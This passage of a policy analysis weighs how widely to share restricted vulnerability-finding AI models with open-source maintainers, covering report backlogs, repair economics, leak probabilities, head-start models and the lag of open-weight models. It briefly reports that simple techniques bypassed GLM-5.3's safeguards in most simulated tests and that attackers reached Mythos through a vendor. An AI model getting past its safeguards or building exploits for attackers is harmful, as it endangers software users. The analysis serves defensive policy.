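- weakest link: min(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*)
- best effort: max(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*)

Suppose three people contribute 8, 3 and 1 units of effort, and access to a model would add 4 units to whoever gets it.

| Who gets access | Total effort | Weakest link | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| The person contributing 8 | 16 | 1 | 12 |
| The person contributing 3 | 16 | 1 | 8 |
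| The person contributing 1 | 16 | 3 | 8 |

If security depends only on total effort, it makes no difference who gets access. If it depends on the best effort, access should go to the strongest person. If it depends on the weakest link, access should go to the person doing the least, though security then rises only to 3 because someone else becomes the weakest link.

Finding a particular flaw depends on the best effort of any one researcher. Once a capable researcher has reported it, a second report only gives the maintainer a duplicate to read, so giving one researcher access to the model is enough. Searching millions of lines of code depends more on the total effort of everyone searching, as long as they divide up the work. If they all use the same model on the same famous projects, they will mostly find the same flaws.

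The least secure package and the slowest stage of repair limit how much a program's security can improve. A program that relies on ten packages may still be open to attack after nine of them are safe. Each flaw has to pass through every stage from discovery to installation of the patch. If a project finds 50 flaws a month and can patch only five, a model that doubles the number it finds will still leave it patching five.

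Varian also examined how much effort people choose to make when each considers only their own costs and benefits. When the outcome depends on total effort or the best single effort, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs tends to do the work while everyone else free-rides. When it depends on the weakest effort, the person with the least to gain relative to their costs sets the level for everyone. A bank that relies on a library has good reason to pay for a scan. An unpaid maintainer gains little from another evening of reviewing patches, so more scanning won't speed up repairs unless somebody also reduces the maintainer's workload.

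### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

In May 2026, Anthropic published results from scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model had found 6,202 flaws that it estimated were high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

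Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The total of 75 makes repairs look slower than they were, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to the load on people who already had too much to do.

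Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 75 out of 530. The table compares the November figures from Anthropic (2026) with Anthropic's May totals for all severities. Those totals come from an earlier version of the same dashboard (Anthropic) and from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
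|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

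That is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and some of the real flaws may be too minor to fix. Maintainers had responded to more than 70% of the reports, which suggests that most of them read what they receive and that the delay comes later. Reports are also delayed before they reach maintainers. Of the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others.

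### Overloaded inboxes and Mozilla's 271 fixes

Anthropic is only one of many organisations sending reports. The OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation has estimated that bug reports take between two and eight hours each. At that rate, 70 would take 140 to 560 hours, roughly the monthly work of one to three and a half full-time employees, though a simple enquiry presumably takes less time than a report.

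In January, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, ended its paid bug bounties after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. By the summer, according to Robinson, maintainers were struggling with the number of good reports instead. A model can help a maintainer discard false reports and group duplicates, but each genuine flaw still needs its own repair.

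Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 180 of the 271 were high severity. Mozilla had connected the model to systems it already used to test Firefox automatically. These systems ran many tests in parallel, removed duplicates, tracked each bug, checked the patches and put them into a release.

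Mozilla had also shown earlier in the year that it could handle outside reports. Anthropic sent it 112, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so its engineers had to review about five reports for each vulnerability. A company with a security team can review that many, but a volunteer with one free evening a week might need months. Mozilla's results are strong evidence that a restricted model helps a well-staffed team, but much weaker evidence that it would help a project with no staff.

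### How maintainers' hours turn into fixes

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* divides the cost of repairing flaws into five parts:

*total cost = finding + confirming + proving impact + preparing the fix + maintainer's review and release*

AI has made finding flaws much easier. In open source, the work that follows often falls on unpaid volunteers. The paper proposes that whoever finds a flaw should confirm it and prepare a patch before contacting the maintainer. It would judge such work by the number of accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time.

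Suppose the two maintainers of project B, the compression library, have ten hours a week between them and receive 40 reports, of which 20 describe real and distinct flaws. Checking a report takes two hours, and writing and testing a patch takes six. With a restricted model, the maintainers could check a report in half an hour and write a patch in three hours. Reviewing a finished patch from somebody else takes two hours.

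| What B's maintainers get | Hours needed for 20 fixes | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked reports | 40 × 2 + 20 × 6 = 200 | 20 |
| Checked reports | 20 × 6 = 120 | 12 |
| Unchecked reports and access to the model | 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 80 | 8 |
| Checked reports with tested patches | 20 × 2 = 40 | 4 |

Access to the model more than halves a maintainer's work, but tested patches leave only half as much work as access does. Whether patches are better than access depends mostly on how long it takes to review a stranger's patch. At four hours each, patches would be no better than access, and at five hours they would be worse. A maintainer has to understand what the change does and whether it breaks anything else, and since the xz backdoor, maintainers have had good reason to be wary of strangers who offer help. Careless testing can also do serious damage. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of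 the security firm CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

### Who sets the order of repair

Several programmes now help maintainers without giving them the model. Somebody still has to decide whose software flaws to fix first, and some people learn of each fix before everyone else. The table is partly inference, because some organisers have published few details.

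| Kind of help | Who sets the order of repair | Who sees fixes first |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning on a project's behalf, as Anthropic does | Anthropic decides what to report first, and the maintainer decides what to fix | The maintainer |
| Tested patches from a company that uses the software | The company, until it submits the patch | The company, then the maintainer |
| Akrites | Its members, through lists of priorities | Its response team, then the maintainer, then Linux distributions |
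| Gold Eagle, a US government programme | Probably federal agencies | Unclear, but probably the agencies and companies taking part |
| Patch the Planet, run by OpenAI and Trail of Bits | Probably the organisers when choosing projects, and the maintainer within each project | The experts and the maintainer |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | Anthropic chooses the organisations, which choose what to repair | The funded organisation and the maintainer |

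The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June with Anthropic, OpenAI, several large technology companies, two banks and others. Each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers. A shared response team removes duplicate reports, confirms that each flaw is real and sends the maintainer a patch. Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, wants anyone who asks Akrites for help with a flaw to submit a patch too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, Akrites received thousands of reports within two months of its launch, and about 30% were duplicates.

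Francis Perron (2026), who directs the response team, told a security mailing list that the team would by default have a patch ready before disclosing anything and would try to involve maintainers early. Linux distributions would get fixes shortly before publication, as they do under existing embargoes. Some developers feared that Akrites would take over projects that repaired flaws too slowly, but its announcement limits that role to critical packages with no active maintainer. There may be many of these, since Robinson estimates that 16% to 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. Such a project needs a person with authority to publish a release more than it needs a restricted model.

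A more serious concern is that Akrites' members set its priorities. Project D, the date library, has many users at banks and would probably have several advocates, because Citi and JPMorganChase are members. Project E, the patient-records system for rural clinics, might have none. The members can reasonably reply that they are paying for the work and that it benefits everyone who uses the same software. Akrites could still reserve perhaps a fifth of its engineers' time for critical projects that no member has put forward.

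Other schemes give paying customers a fix before the public gets it. Members of Athena, a coalition run by the software company Chainguard, pool flaws they have found with restricted models. Chainguard patches the flaws privately and gives members the repaired versions, and the coalition then coordinates disclosure to the original projects. Red Hat and IBM offer a similar service called Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier. Customers submit flaws in the exact software versions they run and receive a repaired version, while Red Hat works with the project to check that the fix is acceptable.

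These customers pay for repairs that might not happen otherwise, and the public may eventually benefit. Until then, a bank's copy of a library may be safe while a clinic's copy isn't. Akrites' founders, who include Chainguard, warned in their letter that each additional organisation that knows of an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. If a flaw leaks from a group of customers who already have the fix, everyone else bears most of the harm.

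Keeping flaws secret may also achieve less than it used to. When Akrites launched, Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, argued that a flaw AI models can find is no longer really secret, and that treating it as secret could delay the fix. The large number of duplicates supports his argument, because if several defenders have found the same flaw independently, an attacker could too. That makes it harder to justify giving customers a long lead over the public.

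The US government launched Gold Eagle in July to build a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and American critical infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government wants to involve its civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, as well as the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies. A federal programme could send fixes to water and power companies quickly, but it has less reason to prioritise a library used mostly abroad. The order in which flaws are fixed matters even more if foreign maintainers can't see how the agencies decide it.

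Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers. Anthropic says the grants will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating repairs in ways other projects can copy, and protecting software from whole classes of attack. The company is starting with a few large pilot grants.

Credits pay for computing but not for anybody's time, and those in OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders have the same limit. In cash, $35 million would employ 175 engineers for a year at $200,000 each. The credits could still save a lot of work if the funded organisations already have engineers who can turn a model's output into tested patches. If they don't, the fund could easily leave the same few maintainers with more reports to handle. OpenAI's Patch the Planet comes closer to dealing with the shortage of people, because it offers experts'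 time as well as computing.

### The case for giving maintainers their own access

Maintainers may reply that they can do all this faster themselves if they have the model. They know the code, have its tests, and can publish a fix without persuading anyone else to accept it. They can also scan new code before releasing it, so some flaws never reach users. If a maintainer both finds and fixes a flaw, fewer outsiders have to know about it.

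The best evidence that access is what maintainers lack comes from companies. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its tool for scanning code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The 2,100 may include many minor flaws, and the customers probably had paid staff. They also used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, so the comparison is better evidence for giving maintainers good tools than for giving them a restricted model.

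Some maintainers evidently think they can filter reports themselves. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Robinson also plans to offer maintainers tools for searching their own code. The tools come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest to build systems that find and repair flaws automatically.

Survey evidence is less encouraging, and shows that tools can create work as well as save it. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reported that AI coding tools made security development 17% faster, but that false alarms from scanning tools added 30% to workloads. The two percentages measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other to find a net effect. Better models also raise fewer false alarms, as the 90.6% figure for Mythos Preview suggests.

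Access probably helps most where maintainers have some time but spend too much of it sorting reports and writing routine patches. For someone with no time, a tested patch or a paid colleague would be more useful. An allocator should also check what help a project already gets. In the earlier estimate for B, access removed 60% of the risk. If Akrites' patches already remove 50 of those 60 percentage points, access adds only 10, and the number of people it spares falls from 150,000 to 25,000. B would then drop from first place to last, behind A's 80,000 and C's 40,000, assuming neither gets similar help.

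Nobody has published a good test of how much access helps volunteers, but a lottery would make one fairly easy to run. If a company drew 150 winners from 600 eligible maintainers, it could compare the winners with the other 450 after three months by counting accepted fixes and asking maintainers how many hours they had spent. The company should count winners who never used their credits, because otherwise it would be comparing the most active winners with everyone who lost.

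## How fast a head start is lost as more people are let in

A trial like that would show how much access helps volunteers, but admitting them may also put other defenders at risk, because attackers could steal any new user's account. Supporters of narrow access worry that this risk grows quickly. Supporters of broad access reply that attackers will soon have similar models anyway. The two sides were already at odds in spring 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly fighting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to the 50 or so in Project Glasswing, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

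### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each recipient has a chance *p* of leaking access to the model in a given month. The chance that one recipient doesn't leak it is 1 − *p*. If recipients are independent, the chance that none of *n* recipients leaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The table assumes that *p* is 0.1%.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak in one month | Chance of a leak in six months |
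|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 26% |
| 200 | 18% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 86% | Over 99% |

Adding 70 organisations to the first 50 would have raised the monthly chance from 5% to 11%. But these results depend heavily on the 0.1% figure, which is only an example. At 0.01%, 2,000 recipients would be no riskier than 200 at 0.1%.

Leaks are unlikely to be independent. Many recipients use the same contractors, cloud companies and sign-in services, so one break-in could expose several of them. If 200 recipients formed 20 groups of ten, and the members of each group always leaked together, the monthly chance of a leak would be 2% instead of 18%. Other leaks have little to do with the number of recipients. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and turning away volunteer maintainers wouldn't have prevented that.

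Recipients aren't equally risky either. Twenty careless recipients, each with a monthly risk of 1%, pose about the same total risk as 200 with a risk of 0.1% each. A lone maintainer may have a poorly protected laptop even after passing an identity check, but a company with 75 approved users has 75 accounts to protect. Counting that company as one recipient can make a programme for large firms look safer than it is.

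The harm from a leak depends on what escapes. Approved users normally reach a restricted model through a company's servers and never hold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company can therefore close a stolen account, which it couldn't do with stolen weights. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen each month, and each theft takes a week to notice. With 2,000 recipients, at least one stolen account would be in use about 37% of the time, compared with about 4.5% with 200 recipients. An attacker could do a lot of damage in a week, but defenders would still have an advantage over all the other attackers.

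### What happened under earlier embargoes

The linux-distros mailing list is a standing group that gets early notice of flaws under embargo. As Perron confirmed in August, projects write to it after fixing a flaw, so Linux distributions can prepare and test their packages before the announcement.

To join the list, a distribution must be actively maintained and have users outside its own organisation. It must also have at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. The list's moderator once asked whether admitting Qlustar, a small distribution, would significantly benefit its users, which is close to asking how much harm admission would prevent. Volunteers can meet these requirements. Linderud, who works on the community-run distribution Arch Linux, reports having handled several embargoes.

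The list limits secrecy to 14 days and prefers less than seven, which greatly reduces the risk of a leak. If 50 members each had a 0.1% monthly chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be about 2% over two weeks and 30% over seven months. Members also have to restrict access internally. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, wrote that putting an embargoed flaw in a bug tracker open to all of a member's staff would break the list's policy.

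Preparing packages in advance has become more valuable because attackers can now quickly turn a published fix into an exploit. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

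Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A Google researcher found it by March 2014. According to a timeline in The Sydney Morning Herald, Google repaired its own servers before telling OpenSSL's developers on 1 April; Cloudflare and Akamai also had early notice, but Amazon, Yahoo and Ubuntu did not.

On 7 April OpenSSL's developers learned that a Finnish company, Codenomicon, had found the same flaw independently. They released the fix that day, because two discoveries so close together made waiting more dangerous. A later study led by Zakir Durumeric found no evidence of attacks before the announcement, but attackers were trying to exploit the flaw within a day of it. One stole about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Warning more distributions might have made repaired packages available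 sooner, though the agency would still have had to install them.

Meltdown and Spectre are processor flaws that let a program read memory it shouldn't be able to see. Google told Intel, AMD and Arm about them in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. The secret held for about seven months but came out six days early, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux's public code and The Register reported on them. Those changes were repairs for the flaws, so the secret could come out without anyone breaking the embargo.

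Those left out included Debian, OpenBSD, many smaller cloud companies and the US government's computer emergency team. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, complained that Intel had even kept the Linux companies it did inform from talking to one another. The smaller cloud companies had to quickly set up a group to share what they knew. Intel withdrew some early updates because they made computers restart. No large wave of attacks followed, so the known harm was mostly rushed and duplicated work.

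In both cases, the secret came out because others found the flaw independently or noticed the repairs, and there is no sign that an extra recipient leaked it. Two famous cases are too few to show how often recipients leak, and an embargo that included everyone might well have failed sooner. But AI models make it easier to find flaws independently and to work them out from patches, so keeping the group small now protects a secret for less time than it did in 2014.

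### A race between one defender and one attacker

Two models published in 2026 address when a developer should give defenders early access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a game in which the developer moves first. The developer can release a new AI model to everyone, give it to defenders some weeks early, or withhold it from both defenders and attackers.

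One defender and one attacker then race over up to three flaws, and each attempts one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About a ninth of users then install the patch each week. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each attempt has a fixed chance of success, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

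Under the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use for Mythos Preview, an attacker who finds the flaw independently needs about 7 weeks on average to build an exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, and the defender usually ships the patch first. Giving both sides a better model makes both faster, but the defender still finishes later, so the gap between the two models matters more than how good either one is.

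Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate the chances from benchmark results in the role of five kinds of security expert. For each of four model releases, they then drew 150 sets of values within the spread of those estimates. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of draws, depending on the release, with Mythos Preview at 95%. The result survives disagreement between the simulated experts, but they all run on one model and may share its mistakes.

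The researchers also had to assume what delay costs the developer, and they chose a value from the range in which a limited window was best. For Mythos Preview, early release remained the best choice at every cost they examined, but the ideal length of the window changed. At their chosen cost, with two flaws, the ideal window was 24 weeks, and attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.27 a week.

The game can't help a company choose between 50 recipients and 2,000, because it has a single defender, nobody leaks, and the attacker can't get a comparable model from anyone else during the window. But how fast the defender writes and tests patches affected the outcome most, which tentatively favours admitting recipients who can do that work, including maintainers with enough time.

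### Tying release to tested patches

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, allows for attackers who get a comparable model elsewhere, by stealing one, building one or downloading a rival's. A head start is useful only if defenders put protection in place before that happens and before the developer's own public release. If both sides finish at random times, the chance of success is:

*μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

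Here *μ* is the rate at which a typical defender deploys protection, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the defender's chance of winning a race with no deadline, and the rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's baseline, defenders need an average of 4.8 months and sophisticated attackers need 12.6. A six-month window succeeds 60% of the time under those assumptions. If attackers need only five months on average, the success rate falls to 47%. An unlimited window would raise it only to 51%, while cutting the defenders' average to 1.5 months would raise it to 76%. Helping recipients finish sooner therefore raises the success rate much more than giving them more time.

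For this reason Commey would tie public release to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of open-source dependencies, rather than to a fixed date, which can pass with nothing repaired. But a slow project could delay release until long after attackers have caught up, leaving excluded maintainers worse off than everyone else. Commey partly addresses this by recommending a review whenever a new foreign model appears or a repair is missed.

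The model compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders access first in 31.3%, permanent controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges of assumptions as illustrations. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

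In Commey's model, reaching more defenders always helps, because the model leaves out leaks from recipients. Leaks are easy to include, since the rates of independent routes can be summed. If 200 recipients each have a 0.1% monthly chance of leaking, the first leak comes after five months on average, the same average wait as for the substitute in the example above. Attackers then have two equally fast routes, and the six-month window's chance of success drops from 47% to 33%.

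### How far behind open-weight models are

For most attackers, the most likely substitute for a restricted tool is an open-weight model. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short security tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks against company networks. AISI treats the second result as weaker because it had fewer simulated networks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found a gap of about four months in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

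Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, slightly more than Mythos Preview. Z.ai also staged its release, but gave selected security partners only two weeks of access before publishing the weights.

A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that attackers now had access to models similar to Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By that measure, the head start that began in April lasted less than five months.

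Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about free rivals, but an independent estimate roughly supports its warning. The research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 performed like the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted back that far from late October, to about the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

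The gap looks longer in October because it grows every day until a better open model arrives. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on a general index, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

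Raschka measured general ability, so two or three months is probably too low an estimate for security work. Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

A reasonable estimate of the head start for security work in late 2026 is four to seven months, with a real chance that it is longer for the hardest tasks. The 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues calculated would have run from 7 April to 22 September, ending about three weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A maintainer who gets access two months after the first partners has two to five months left.

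Some attackers will catch up sooner, particularly governments with their own models, and others will take longer to learn to use what they download. Blanco reports that by 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. That is mildly reassuring, but victims seldom find out which model an attacker used.

Open weights also give access to maintainers who were left out. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen reported. Anyone with the hardware, or the money to rent it, can now run GLM-5.3. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 at about $46. A volunteer whom Anthropic turns away may therefore wait only a few months for a similar model, but attackers will get it on the same day.

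### How the window changes the best number of recipients

Suppose each recipient again has a 0.1% monthly chance of leaking, and one leak ends the head start for everyone. The table gives the average head start if an open-weight model would otherwise end it after six months or two months.

| Recipients | Six-month window | Two-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2 months | 1.9 months |
| 200 | 3.5 months | 1.6 months |
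| 2,000 | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |

With a six-month window, expanding from 200 recipients to 2,000 shortens the head start of each of the first 200 by about three months and gives each newcomer a head start of half a month. The expansion reduces total harm only if the average newcomer prevents at least two thirds as much harm per month as the average early recipient. With a two-month window, the early recipients have less head start to lose, so the average newcomer needs to prevent only about a quarter as much harm per month as the average early recipient.

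If the first 200 places went to the makers of operating systems and browsers, 1,800 volunteer projects might well fail the first test and pass the second. A long window therefore makes it worth choosing recipients carefully and leaves time to do it. A month spent ranking applicants uses a sixth of a six-month window but half of a two-month one.

These figures are based on the assumption that one stolen account ends the head start, which makes broad access look worse. If a company closes stolen accounts within a week, early recipients lose much less of their head start when newcomers are admitted, and admitting thousands could make sense even with six months to go. If recipients held the model weights themselves, a single leak would be permanent, and the case for a small group would be far stronger.
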